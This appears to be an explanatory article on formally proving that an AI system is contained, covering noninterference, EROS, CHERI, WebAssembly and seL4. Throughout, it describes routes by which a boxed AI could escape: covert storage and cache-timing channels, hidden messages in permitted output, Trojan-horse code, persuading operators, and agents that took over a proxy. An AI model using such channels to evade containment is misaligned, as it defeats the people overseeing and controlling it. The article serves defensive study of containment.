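# Proving that an AI system is contained: air gaps, sandboxes and boxing as formal specifications

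## What it means to specify that an AI cannot get out

AI containment means preventing an AI system from affecting anything outside a stated boundary, or sending information across it, except in permitted ways. The boundary may be a locked room, a single computer, or a layer of software that passes messages between a program and a network. Computer scientists have worked on boundaries for untrusted programs since the early 1970s, and writers on AI safety later proposed them for AI systems that might try to escape.

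An engineer can test a boundary by trying to get through it. A proof starts from a specification, a mathematical statement of what a system may and may not do, and establishes that every possible run of the system satisfies it, including runs that nobody thought to try. Researchers have produced such proofs for operating systems, processors and cloud software. Whether they can do the same for containment depends on whether anyone can write down "the AI stays inside" exactly enough to prove it. This has been possible for a simplified machine since 1982. The difficulty is that the simplification leaves out features of real machines, and that a useful AI has to send something out.

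An air gap is the absence of any network or data connection between a machine and the outside, but defining it precisely takes care. One widely used definition requires that two systems have no physical connection and that people move any data between them by hand. Ben Wilson suggested adding "or wirelessly" to the definition in 2022, on a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers set rules. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied that he would expect only physical manipulation to overcome such a separation.

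A sandbox is a software environment that limits what the program inside it can read, change or contact. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out that AI researchers also use the word for simulators and supervised trials, which impose quite different boundaries. The paper's formal description of a sandbox has eight components, including residual risk, meaning whatever crosses the boundary despite the controls.

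Boxing means running a possibly dangerous AI in an isolated environment with limited, supervised output. A box might consist of an air-gapped machine, a sandbox on that machine, and an operator (a person who runs the system, reads its output or can change its boundary).

### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the oldest careful statement of the problem, describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. The program needs the data to do its job, so the customer cannot deny it access but wants assurance that it will not pass the data to its owner. A leak usually leaves the customer no evidence, whereas a wrong answer is itself evidence that the program failed. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and Roman Yampolskiy restated it for AI in 2012.

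Lampson wanted to confine any program, whoever wrote it. He required only that it be unable to leak information, even if confinement stopped it from working.

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next, since it could otherwise store the customer's data and return them when its owner calls. Forbidding the program to call any other program is then enough to confine it. Lampson considered this rule, total isolation, impractical because even asking the operating system for a file counts as a call and can leak data. A weaker rule, transitivity, allows calls to another program if that program is under the same confinement or if the customer trusts it. Nobody can confine the operating system itself, so the customer has to trust it not to leak data or help a confined program do so.

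Lampson described three kinds of channel through which a confined program can leak information: storage, legitimate and covert. A storage channel is anything the operating system keeps that the confined program can write and an outside program can read. He included files and the locks that stop two programs from opening the same file at once. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, in which it could encode a few bits of the customer's data. A covert channel is one that nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how fast the computer runs. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* explains that researchers now count storage channels as covert too, and treat legitimate channels as cases of information hiding. This wider sense of "covert channel" suits AI better. It covers any path not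 meant for communication that a program inside the boundary uses on purpose to send information out.

The remedy for legitimate and covert channels was masking, in which the caller decides everything the program sends through them. For example, the caller computes the bill in advance from the vendor's published rules, and the vendor may refuse the job. The operating system must then make the program's visible behaviour match the caller's choice, for instance by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. If that takes too many resources, the caller can settle for a cap on the rate of leakage.

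All of this depends on listing every channel and blocking each one. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he offered the examples he could think of as a plausibility argument. An AI searching for a way out can look for channels that are not on the list.

### Noninterference

In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer found a definition that needs no list. They asked whether anything one party does makes a difference to what another party can observe. If it makes none, no information has passed, whatever the channel. The National Computer Security Center (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, gives the definition in a compact form. With an AI and an outside observer as the two parties, it reads:

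O(w) = O(w/A), for every sequence w

Here the computer is a machine that takes one input at a time, changes its internal state, and returns an output to whoever supplied the input. A is the AI and O is the outside observer. The letter w stands for a sequence of inputs from any of the machine's users, beginning when the machine starts up and ending with an input from O. O(w) is the output that O receives for that last input, and w/A is the same sequence with all of A's inputs deleted. So the equation requires that O receive the same output as it would if the AI had supplied no inputs.

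The definition is attractive for AI because it must hold "for every sequence". A proof therefore covers an AI of any ability and needs no assumption about the AI's goals. However, the log of a single run cannot establish the property, because the equation compares that run with one that did not happen.

Checking infinitely many sequences one by one is impossible, and a result known as the unwinding theorem avoids it. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, proves a version with three conditions. Group the machine's states so that two states belong together when they look alike to the observer. Then show that:

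- the observer's inputs produce the same outputs in states that look alike
- any single input takes states that look alike to states that look alike
- an input from the AI leaves the state looking, to the observer, as it did before.

If these conditions hold for each single step, induction on the length of the sequence proves the equation for every sequence. Engineers can check single steps against the operations a machine offers, which is why the theorem became a basis for verifying real systems.

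Noninterference is so strict that it can reject harmless systems. *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, gives the example of a system that scrambles one inside user's message with another inside user's random key before sending it out. If the key is truly random, an outsider learns nothing about the message, but the system still fails noninterference because deleting the inside users' inputs changes the output. A weaker property, nondeducibility, accepts this system because it requires only that the outsider can never rule out any inside input. But it also accepts a key whose bits are zero 99 percent of the time, which leaves nearly the whole message readable. Noninterference is therefore the safer goal for an AI that might exploit any regularity.

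### A shared disk

Suppose an AI and an outside user share a disk with one free block left. The AI can take the block or give it back, and the user can see whether a flag reads "full" or "not full".

Let w be the sequence "the AI takes the block, the user looks". The user sees "full". Without the AI's action, the sequence is "the user looks", and the user sees "not full". The outputs differ, so the machine violates noninterference. The AI can use this difference to send one bit each time the user looks, taking the block to send a 1 and leaving it free to send a 0. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), a bulletin for developers of the Multics operating system, described filling a shared resource in this way as the classic storage covert channel.

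If looking at the flag was the user's only action, then once the flag is removed, nothing the AI does can change what the user sees, and the equation holds for every sequence. But a real user can also ask for disk space, and a refusal carries the same bit as the flag did. Loepere fixed this by giving each process a fixed share of the disk, with the shares adding up to no more than the whole, so that a process that fills its own share leaves the others untouched. The property then holds in the model again.

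The model has no clock, however, so an output can be "yes" but not "yes, after forty milliseconds". On a real disk, requests from the AI and the user wait for the same moving parts, and a user with a stopwatch can tell when the AI is keeping those parts busy. This is a timing channel, which carries information in how long things take. The proof remains true, but the bit still gets out because the proof assumes that outputs are the only way to obtain information, according to slides from Purdue University. Another set of Purdue slides reports that Steven Lipner had already considered a remedy in 1975, in which each program would see a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, since every user also has a sense of time from outside the system. The information-flow proof for a real system, the small operating-system kernel seL4, also leaves out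 timing, as Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Time Protection*.

### Permitted flows

If a machine satisfies the equation, people outside it cannot tell whether the AI has ever done anything. This works well for a stranger's program on a shared computer, but it is useless for an AI that people want to consult, because its answers have to reach them. The specification must therefore include permitted flows, meaning information it expressly allows across the boundary.

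Rushby worked out how to specify that one part of a system may influence another only through certain components, using an encryption device as his example. Readable messages arrive on one side of the device and leave for a network on the other. The message bodies pass through an encryption unit, while the headers go through a bypass because network switches have to read them. The first side influences the second, but it must do so only through these two components. In the formal definition, which builds on work by Haigh and Young, an action on the first side may make a difference on the second only if one of the two components acts in between.

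The same scheme fits a boxed AI. A gate, either a filter or a human reader, replaces the encryption unit, and the specification requires that the AI affect the outside only when the gate acts in between. A proof of this property rules out every route around the gate that the model can represent, but it does not limit what goes through the gate. Once the gate has acted, the definition allows every earlier action of the AI to influence what the outsider sees, and it does not restrict that influence to the answer to the question. Rushby noted that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem.

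The AI's permitted output is hard to secure because it can carry a hidden message. Millen gives the standard example of a picture in which the two lowest-order bits of each pixel carry a secret message, since no viewer would notice the change. A gate that lets the picture through also lets the message through. Masking, or fixing the output in advance, works for a bill that the customer can compute, but somebody who could compute the AI's answer would have no reason to ask. A designer can instead limit the AI to k fixed replies. Each reply then carries at most log₂ k bits, or one bit for a yes-or-no reply, provided that its timing carries nothing. This limits the amount of information but not its consequences, since a single "yes" may settle whether somebody builds a machine to the AI's design.

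### Unwilling victims and willing senders

Security researchers distinguish covert channels from side channels by whether the sender cooperates. In a side channel, as Ge and colleagues define it, the sender is a victim whose normal work happens to affect something an attacker can measure. For example, a program that encrypts data may leave traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory it shares with other programs. A covert channel can use the same cache, but its sender takes part on purpose, which makes it the worst case for the rate of leakage.

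The programmers of a victim program can help protect its secret. Confinement cannot rely on such help, because the confined program may itself be sending the secret out. Ge and colleagues therefore conclude that only protection the operating system imposes on every program can support confinement.

Their two test scenarios show how much the two tasks differ. In the cloud scenario, customers who distrust one another run virtual machines on the same processor. Those machines can reach the outside world anyway, so a willing sender cannot be stopped, and the researchers aimed only to stop one customer from stealing another's secrets. In the confinement scenario, untrusted code handles sensitive data and must not leak them. To make this tractable, they assumed that only one party's programs run at a time. Programs that run simultaneously can signal at a high rate through the memory bus, the shared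 path to memory, and the researchers thought this channel probably could not be closed on 2018 hardware. They knew of no side-channel attack through the bus, so a cloud provider worried about theft could leave it alone, but someone containing an AI would have to prevent programs from signalling through it.

Much work on isolation concerns data theft, because that is what customers of shared computers fear. AI containment must prevent theft too, since an AI may try to read its neighbour's data, but it must also stop the AI from deliberately sending data to a neighbour that is listening. Noninterference rules out leaks whether or not the sender intends them, provided that the proof covers flows from the AI to the outside and that the modelled observer sees everything a real one would.

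Adding noise to a channel only lowers its data rate. Lampson observed that a sender with any effect on the system, however small, can always choose an encoding that gets the data through reliably. Under the US government criteria that Loepere was working to, developers had to remove or slow down any channel faster than 100 bits per second and could disregard one slower than 1 bit per second. Millen objected that a user's most valuable secret is probably a 512-bit encryption key. At 1 bit per second, that key would leak in under nine minutes, and an AI that kept sending for a month could leak more than 300 kilobytes.

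### How a true proof can miss an escape

Every proof about a machine depends on a trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct without proving it. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not the reliance is wise. For an operating system, the trusted base normally includes the processor and often the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. If the compiler has a fault, the machine may leak even though the proof is valid. The trusted base always includes the specification. A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but only careful reading can check that the specification captures what people meant.

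A leak can also occur without a fault. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Even if the trusted base has no errors and the proof is correct, an AI could still get out through a channel that the model omits, a flow that the specification permits, or a person.

Early in his career, Millen proved at the research organisation MITRE that an experimental kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules about which programs may read and write which objects. The kernel's designer then explained in a meeting how a program with access to secrets could signal to one without access by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct, but the model did not cover this channel. Millen (1987) makes the general point that a computer holds sources of information other than the stored objects to which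 it controls access, including even the error message that denies access. Checking for noninterference would have revealed the quota channel, because a change in the quota changes an output, but it would not have revealed a signal sent through delays, because the definition does not model time.

An AI could get out through a flow that the specification permits, even if the model has no gap. If the specification allows the AI to deliver finished software to its operator, the AI could deliver what Loepere calls a Trojan horse, a program that does useful work and conceals other code. The operator would carry it across the boundary and run it, and the proof that nothing bypassed the gate would still hold.

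Security analyses have traditionally left people out. The National Computer Security Center excluded channels that only administrators or operators could exploit, on the ground that such people "must be trusted anyway". This was reasonable for its purposes, since an operator who wants to betray secrets has easier methods than a covert channel. Lampson likewise allowed a confined program to tell its caller anything. With a boxed AI, the caller is the operator, who may have no wish to betray anyone but may still connect a cable because the AI has given a convincing reason to. Noninterference cannot capture this influence because its equation deletes the AI's inputs but keeps the operator's. It therefore compares the real run with one in which the operator makes the same connection even though the AI never did anything.

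## EROS: a proof that a program is confined by the access it holds

While noninterference defines containment by what an outside observer can see, another approach defines it by what the program can reach. The operating system gives each program access tokens. Each token is an unforgeable reference that grants its holder one specific right, such as reading one file or sending messages to one service. A program cannot use an object at all without a token for it, so whether the program is confined depends on which tokens it starts with and which ones it can obtain later.

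On most other operating systems, a program usually runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so an AI agent can open any file that its user can open unless an extra restriction prevents it.

*Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (Shapiro and Weber, 2000) proved that tokens can confine a program in EROS, a research operating system. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* (Shapiro, 1996) describes EROS as a pure token system, in which programs reach objects only through tokens. The kernel, the operating system's privileged core, enforces this rule. Its code took up less than 64 kilobytes.

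### The check before a program starts

Suppose a user wants to run a program written by a stranger. In EROS, a trusted system program called the constructor creates the new process (a running copy of the program) and checks the tokens it will start with. Shapiro (2005) explained in a mailing-list discussion that the requester can learn from the constructor whether the process will be confined. The constructor checks only the tokens, so nobody has to inspect the stranger's code.

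Shapiro explained in a later message that the check passes only if, for each initial token, either the token is transitively read-only or the requester supplied it and thereby authorised it.

"Transitively" matters because a program with ordinary read-only access to a folder could find in it a token that allows writing to a file. EROS prevents this with "weak" tokens. According to the lecture notes of Heiser (2002), any token that a program fetches through a weak token becomes read-only and weak itself, so the restriction applies to everything the program reaches through it.

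Answering questions from Brunswick (2005), Shapiro added that a token for sending messages to another process does not normally count as transitively read-only. The stranger therefore cannot secretly give the program a way to send messages to a process of his own, because the requester would have to authorise that token.

Each time EROS creates a process, it also authenticates the source of the process's storage. Shapiro's reason was that a program can't guarantee anything about its behaviour if others can alter its data. Containment also needs the storage to be exclusive, because a program could leak information by writing it to memory that an outsider can read.

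The EROS shell, which users use to start programs, checks for confinement all the time. Most other programs check only in special circumstances, such as when they run untrusted code. Shapiro noted that nearly all EROS programs are confined anyway.

### Tracing what a program can reach

An access graph shows objects and the tokens between them. In this example an AI program starts with two tokens, a weak one for a folder and one for a mail service, which the user has authorised:

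```
AI program --weak-------------> folder -------read and write--> document
AI program --send, authorised-> mail service --connect--------> network
```

The AI can read the folder and fetch the document's token from it. Because the AI fetches that token through a weak token, its copy lets it read the document but never change it. If somebody later adds to the folder a read-and-write token for another file, the AI can read that file too, but cannot change it.

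The AI has no token for the network and could get one only from the mail service, but it can ask the mail service to send a message over the network. The constructor allows this because the user authorised the token for the mail service. If the user had withheld that token, the AI could still read the folder and the document, but it could not change anything outside its own memory.

### Why the proof works

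In outline, the theorem is that a process that passes the constructor's check can affect outside objects only through authorised tokens. A simplified model is enough to follow the argument. Its state is the access graph, which records every object and the tokens it holds, and its operations are the ways programs can use, copy and pass on tokens.

The proof is by induction, as with the unwinding theorem for noninterference. Every operation must preserve the property that each token leading from the confined program to an outside object is weak, authorised, or received through an authorised connection. "The confined program" includes anything it has created.

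The constructor's check establishes this property at the start. The proof then considers each kind of operation:

- copying a token gives a token with the same rights or fewer
- fetching a token through a weak token gives another weak token
- writing through a weak token fails
- creating an object uses the program's own storage, so the new object begins inside the boundary
- receiving a token from outside requires a connection that the requester controls or has authorised.

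No operation breaks the property, so an AI that tries every operation in every order still cannot make itself a token for the network.

The argument also depends on being able to work out in advance which tokens a program could ever obtain. For some access-control schemes, no algorithm can do this in general. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone proved in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* that an algorithm can do so for an abstract model of seL4, a later kernel that also uses tokens. In this take-grant model, holders of suitable tokens can take tokens from other objects or grant tokens to them. They used the result to show how seL4 can enforce confined subsystems, and checked all their proofs by machine.

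### What the theorem leaves out

In the message that Brunswick quotes, Shapiro wrote that tokens can be absolutely confined but that, because of covert channels, "confinement of *data* is not absolutely possible". A program can signal through delays, for example, without a forbidden token, so the access graph has no arrow for that signal. In another message, Shapiro said that nobody knew how to restrict covert channels completely, "not even in the research literature".

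In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use the term "overt confinement" for the property that such systems can enforce. They note that semantic models and specifications cover only overt causation, meaning effects that the model describes.

A covert channel still cannot carry a token. If the AI held a token for a secret file, it could use the channel to send out the contents bit by bit or to follow an accomplice's instructions, but the accomplice would never hold the token. Shapiro pointed out that the accomplice's access therefore ends when somebody kills the program that holds the token. An operator can end this access by stopping the AI, but cannot recover what it has already sent.

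Shapiro also argued that covert channels allow a program to disclose information but not to steal it, so system designers could deal with viruses and hostile plug-ins without closing those channels. Brunswick doubted that the distinction was useful, because an attacker might exploit a bug to make a program disclose its data. The distinction is even less useful for a boxed AI, which may try to disclose data without an attacker's help.

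The second omission concerns services. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, a program's direct access, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. The AI in the example has permission to use the mail service, which gives it some authority over the network. How much depends on how the service behaves. A service that delivers only to the user's own address gives the AI little authority. If a fault lets the AI take over the service, the AI can do everything the service can, as happened in 2026 when AI agents took over a proxy that fetched software packages for them.

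Miller and Shapiro used the same distinction to defend token systems. Earlier attempts to prove that such systems could not enforce confinement were based only on how the access graph might change, and left out the restrictions that programs within it can impose. The defence is convincing, but it means that somebody must verify those programs too. A proof about tokens limits what an AI can do directly, but not what it can signal by using its tokens or what an authorised service might do for it.

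### From the design to the running code

The EROS proof covers the algorithm. For the code, Shapiro reported that "a fairly serious model checking effort" confirmed that it satisfied the formal model. Model checking is an automated search through a system's possible states, and how far its results apply to the code depends on how accurately the model represents it. Shapiro accepted that there could still be bugs.

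He thought this much better than the situation with POSIX, the standard for Unix-like operating systems. EROS at least had a definition of correct behaviour that its code could fail to meet. He argued that POSIX has no comprehensive definition, so it cannot have bugs, "only irritations".

Researchers later closed much of this gap for seL4. *seL4 enforces integrity* presents a machine-checked proof of authority confinement, which puts an upper bound on how programs' access can change. The result holds for the kernel's C code as well as for an abstract model.

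### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable program format that began in web browsers and is now also used elsewhere. A WebAssembly program, called a module, starts with no access to the computer around it. As *Exploring the Use of WebAssembly in HPC* (2023) explains, the module can read files or use the network only by calling functions that the surrounding software gives it as imports. These imports play the same role as initial tokens. A module with no import that leads to the network has no ordinary way to reach it.

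The format also confines each module to its own memory. The module refers to memory by position within that area and cannot form an address for anything outside it. This holds only if the runtime, the software that executes the module, enforces the limits correctly.

Researchers have verified parts of this arrangement. *WebAssembly and Security* (2024) lists work that turned the WebAssembly specification into machine-checked mathematics, and a verified interpreter called WasmRef-Isabelle. An interpreter executes a module one instruction at a time, which is slow. Fast runtimes first compile the module into machine code, and a compiler error can let the module escape in a way the specification forbids. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) describes verifying such compilers as an open question. Industrial runtimes are built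 mainly for performance, and the paper assumes a correct runtime where its argument needs one.

The problem is open, but researchers have verified some compiled sandboxes. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) cites 2022 research on provably safe sandboxing with WebAssembly, and WaVe, a verified runtime from 2023. The paper also verifies a system for software fault isolation, which restricts machine code so that it cannot access memory outside its sandbox. These results do not apply to an industrial runtime that uses a different compiler.

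A proof of memory isolation also does not show that the imports are safe. Even if a module stays within its memory, an import that runs any command lets it do almost everything its host can. An import that reads one named file gives it little access.

### CHERI

CHERI builds access tokens into the processor. On a conventional processor, a program refers to memory by a plain number, so a faulty or hostile program can compute the number for somebody else's data. A CHERI token combines the address with limits on which memory the program may use and what it may do there. According to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025), an invalid token is merely data and gives no access.

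The central rule is monotonicity, which forbids a program to derive a stronger token from a weaker one. *SCHERI* (2026) writes a token as (p, b, e, t), where p is its permissions, b and e are the start and end of its memory range, and t is a label used to track information. A token (p, b, e, t) is no stronger than (p′, b′, e′, t′) when:

p ⊑ p′, [b, e) ⊆ [b′, e′) and t = t′

The first condition is that the new permissions do not exceed the original ones, and the second is that the new range lies within the old one. For example, a program with a token for addresses 1000 to 1999 can make one for 1000 to 1099, but not one that extends to 2500.

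According to *Mon CHÉRI* (2024), software can still gain additional tokens in a controlled way when it handles exceptions or uses sealed tokens. A sealed token is unusable until a special instruction unseals it, which lets one part of a program call another without holding that part's access. Monotonicity alone therefore does not confine a program, because the code that unseals tokens must also be correct.

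*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) describes two CHERI prototypes, Morello and CHERIoT. Morello is a server-class processor that Arm developed with the University of Cambridge and SRI International and delivered in 2021. CHERIoT is a Microsoft Research design for small embedded devices.

Researchers have machine-checked security properties of instruction sets, the lists of operations that processors offer to programs, using models complete enough to boot an operating system. *VeriCHERI* (2024) checks the hardware design itself for a weaker form of monotonicity, in which individual tokens may change but the whole set that a task controls can never gain access overall. If R(n) is the memory that the task can reach after n steps, then R(n+1) ⊆ R(n). The EROS argument uses the same kind of property, which is enough for confinement because a program needs only one way to reach forbidden memory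 in order to escape. The 2025 work on CHERIoT-Ibex verifies that the observable behavior of a particular processor is correct.

For software, *Formal Reasoning about Hardware Capability Architectures* develops a "universal contract", a general statement of how tokens limit arbitrary untrusted code. The contract can be used to prove that a trusted program keeps its private data safe whatever code runs beside it. *Cerisier* (2026) extends this reasoning to code that can prove its identity. Both use mathematical models of token machines. Rosemeyer (2025) verified certain key properties of the unsealing mechanism in an operating system for CHERIoT-Ibex, which addressed one of the exceptions to monotonicity.

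These proofs concern different layers and designs, and none covers a complete system from the chip to the application. Speculative execution and hardware faults also need separate treatment. Modern processors speculate by executing instructions before knowing whether the program needs them, and the discarded work can leave measurable traces. *SCHERI* addresses this for programs written so that their secrets do not affect their timing. This protects programs that try to keep their secrets, but does not stop a program from leaking data deliberately. *CHERI under Fault Injection* uses emulation to test what happens when faults disturb the processor, which a proof about correctly working hardware does not cover.

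### AI agents in restricted runtimes

Some AI agent frameworks now put an agent inside a restricted runtime. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe this approach in NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper for the open-source agent OpenClaw. They compare the language model to an untrusted user, the agent's runtime to a kernel, and the model's tools to the operations the kernel offers. On this view, a model's tools should set the limit of what it can do, as a program's tokens do in EROS.

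Many existing agents depart from this principle by receiving their security rules partly as written instructions to the model, which later text can override. Text cannot override the lack of a token in the same way. OpenClaw and similar agents can also install third-party "skills", which may add new tools. The agent's initial access is therefore weak evidence of its access a week later, unless the runtime also controls what it may install.

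Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, OpenClaw, NemoClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot, and found that several of their protections failed even against attackers of modest ability. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. In EROS, the kernel enforces the limits from outside the confined program, and the proof depends on that separation.

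## seL4: an information-flow proof and the timing channels outside it

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to the few services that other programs cannot safely provide. It schedules programs, controls their access to memory, passes messages between them and delivers interrupts, which are signals from devices that need attention. File systems and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Like EROS, it grants access only through tokens.

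The EROS proof shows that there is a limit on what a confined program can reach. For seL4, researchers have also proved a limit on what other programs can learn from a confined program.

### Three proofs

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification allows. If C is the code and A is the specification, the proof establishes that

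execution(C, s, a) ⊆ execution(A, s, a), for every starting state s and sequence of steps a

where "execution" is the set of states that the machine can reach from s by taking the steps in a. When this holds, the code is said to refine the specification. The proof took about 25 person-years.

The second proof, in *seL4 enforces integrity*, shows that a running program can make only the changes its tokens authorise. The proof took about 10 person-months.

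In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that the kernel also controls where information flows. To their knowledge, this was the first complete, machine-checked proof of its kind for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel. It took roughly 51 person-months and 27,756 lines of proof for a kernel with 8,830 lines of C. The team saved effort by reasoning about the 4,970-line abstract specification, then using the kernel's functional correctness proof to extend the result to the C code.

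The theorem suits AI containment because it holds even if every program outside the kernel is malicious after the system has started. These programs may work together, know the code and configuration of the whole machine, execute any instructions and try any kernel call.

### What the information-flow theorem guarantees

An initial program with full authority divides the machine into partitions, gives each one its memory and tokens, and then destroys itself. The theorem applies from that moment. A partition can hold a single program or a whole Linux system.

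Suppose one partition holds an AI, a second holds a gate that checks the AI's output, and a third holds the network software. The policy allows information to flow from the AI to the gate and from the gate to the network, but not directly from the AI to the network. Rushby specified this arrangement for his encryption device.

As with other forms of noninterference, the proof comes down to a condition on single steps. Take any two reachable states of the machine, s and t, and any partition p. Let r be the partition that is running, and write s ~p t when everything p can observe is the same in both states. The condition is:

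if s ~p t and s ~scheduler t, and also s ~r t whenever the policy lets r send information to p, then s′ ~p t′

Here s′ and t′ are any states the machine can reach from s and t in one step, which includes everything a partition does between two timer ticks. Let p be the network partition and r the AI. The policy forbids a direct flow between them, so however the AI's memory differs between s and t, the network partition must observe the same thing in s′ and t′. If the gate is running instead, its contents must match in s and t, because it is allowed to influence the network. Murray and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that this condition is equivalent to the full property, which covers runs of any length.

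Under the theorem, other partitions can learn that a partition ran, but not what it did. The kernel runs the partitions in a fixed rotation, each for a fixed length of time, and every partition is allowed to know this schedule. seL4's original scheduler did not isolate partitions from one another, so the team had to change the C code to use the fixed rotation. The only other change they had to make to the code was one minor edit.

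The proof exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when a program deletes the last token for it. If two partitions hold tokens for the same object, what happens when one deletes its token depends on whether the other still has its own, and that difference can carry a bit of information between them. The fix is to keep a spare copy of each such token where no partition can reach it, so that no partition ever deletes the last one. As a result, the communication paths between partitions can never be removed.

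### Choices that a specification leaves open

A specification usually leaves some choices to the programmer, and those choices can leak secrets. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a random-number service required only to return some integer. A program that returns a secret integer satisfies this requirement.

A one-bit example shows how refinement can lose the security property. Suppose the secret is 0 or 1 and the specification allows either answer. The set of possible answers is {0, 1} whatever the secret is, so the specification gives an observer no way to learn it. Code that always returns the secret has the set of possible answers {0} when the secret is 0 and {1} when it is 1. Both sets lie inside {0, 1}, so the code refines the specification, but anyone who calls the service learns the secret.

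Murray and colleagues avoided this by using a stricter property that refinement preserves. Under this property, the specification cannot leave open any choice whose outcome a program can see. The existing specification of seL4 broke this rule in several places, where the C code made visible choices using data the specification did not mention. The team added the missing detail and repaired the earlier proofs, which took about 23 of the 51 person-months.

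The stricter property also catches leaks through kernel memory that the specification omits, because such a leak would appear as an open choice. But it cannot catch leaks through hardware state that the kernel never reads. Murray and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone adapts seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small storage cells) and forgets to clear them between turns. One partition could leave a message in those registers for the next, and the proof might still succeed.

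### What the proofs assume

The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are that:

- about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct
- the hardware works as the formal model predicts
- no device misuses direct memory access, which lets it read and write memory without going through the processor
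- for the information-flow proof, the hardware model includes every relevant channel.

The project says of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

The 2013 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the kernel's binary correctly implements its C code, which removes this assumption on the processors the proof covers.

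Some of the assumptions restrict what an operator can build. The information-flow theorem requires all interrupts except the timer's to be disabled, so drivers have to keep checking their devices for new data. The restriction on direct memory access is a bigger obstacle for AI, because the graphics processors that run large models normally use it. An operator could more easily use seL4 to confine the programs an AI agent writes and runs than to confine the model itself.

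The gate also needs a proof. It runs on top of the kernel, so its developers have to know exactly what each kernel call does. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, notes that nobody has proved that the abstract specification matches seL4's reference manual. The gap includes calls that wait for another program to act, such as the call to receive a signal. Sison reported in July 2026 that proofs for some motivating cases were almost complete.

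### How a cache leaks information through time

The hardware model behind the 2013 theorem has no clock beyond a count of timer ticks, and Murray and colleagues listed timing channels they knew the kernel had. A partition can make a system call just before its turn ends. The kernel doesn't respond to the timer while it is handling the call, so the next partition starts late and can detect the delay.

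Another channel runs through the cache, which keeps copies of recently used data because main memory is slow. Suppose an AI and a listener take turns on one processor. The listener fills the cache with its own data. While the AI runs, its data displace some of the listener's. In its next turn, the listener finds that some of its data take longer to fetch, and which data are slow depends on which memory the AI used. The theorem still holds, because the AI has touched only its own memory.

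Processors contain many other components of this kind, including branch predictors, which predict what a program will do next; prefetchers, which load data before a program needs it; and buffers that speed up address translation. All of them store traces of recent activity to make later work faster. The instruction set, which defines for programmers what each instruction computes, mostly leaves them out.

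Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks disclosed in January 2018, showed how much this hidden state matters. Both exploit the traces that speculative execution leaves. In Meltdown, an ordinary program can use data from kernel memory in speculative instructions before the processor refuses it access. In Spectre, an attacker causes a non-malicious program to execute fragments of its own code that leave a pattern in the cache. In both attacks, the attacker then recovers the data through a timing channel.

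Spectre also weakened the distinction between programs that leak data by accident and programs that send it on purpose, because the fragments of non-malicious code it exploits behave like a program planted to send signals. Ge and colleagues concluded that covert channels are a real risk even where nobody knows of a side-channel attack.

### Time protection

Operating systems already stop programs from reading one another's memory. Ge and colleagues proposed time protection, in which the operating system also stops programs from affecting one another's timing. Their version of seL4 combines several measures to do this.

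The kernel flushes small caches and predictors, or resets them to a standard state, whenever it switches partitions. It divides larger caches between partitions by a method called page colouring. A cache consists of sets, and an address can occupy only one of them. The kernel can therefore give each partition memory pages that fall into different sets. Pages that compete for the same sets have the same colour, and the number of colours is

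S / (w × P)

where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of places in each set and P is the size of a page. The Intel processor in the tests had a second-level cache of 256 kilobytes with eight places per set. With pages of 4 kilobytes, that gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours to share out. Its first-level data cache held 32 kilobytes, also with eight places per set, which gives a single colour. The kernel cannot divide that cache and has to flush it.

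Flushing creates a channel of its own, because it takes longer when a program has changed more of the cache. The kernel therefore pads each switch, waiting until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next partition.

Finally, each partition gets its own copy of the kernel. In one test, the sender and receiver had separate colours but shared a kernel. The sender made one of three kernel calls or did nothing, and the receiver could tell which from the traces the kernel's code left in the cache. The channel carried 395 bits per second, enough to leak Millen's 512-bit encryption key in 1.3 seconds. With separate kernels, the estimated leak fell from 0.79 bits to 0.0006 bits per attempt.

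Ge and colleagues called the remaining channel "closed or negligible", but it was above the level they would expect from chance. At one attempt every two milliseconds, the channel amounts to 0.3 bits per second. If the leak is real, an AI that encoded its message well could send the key in about half an hour.

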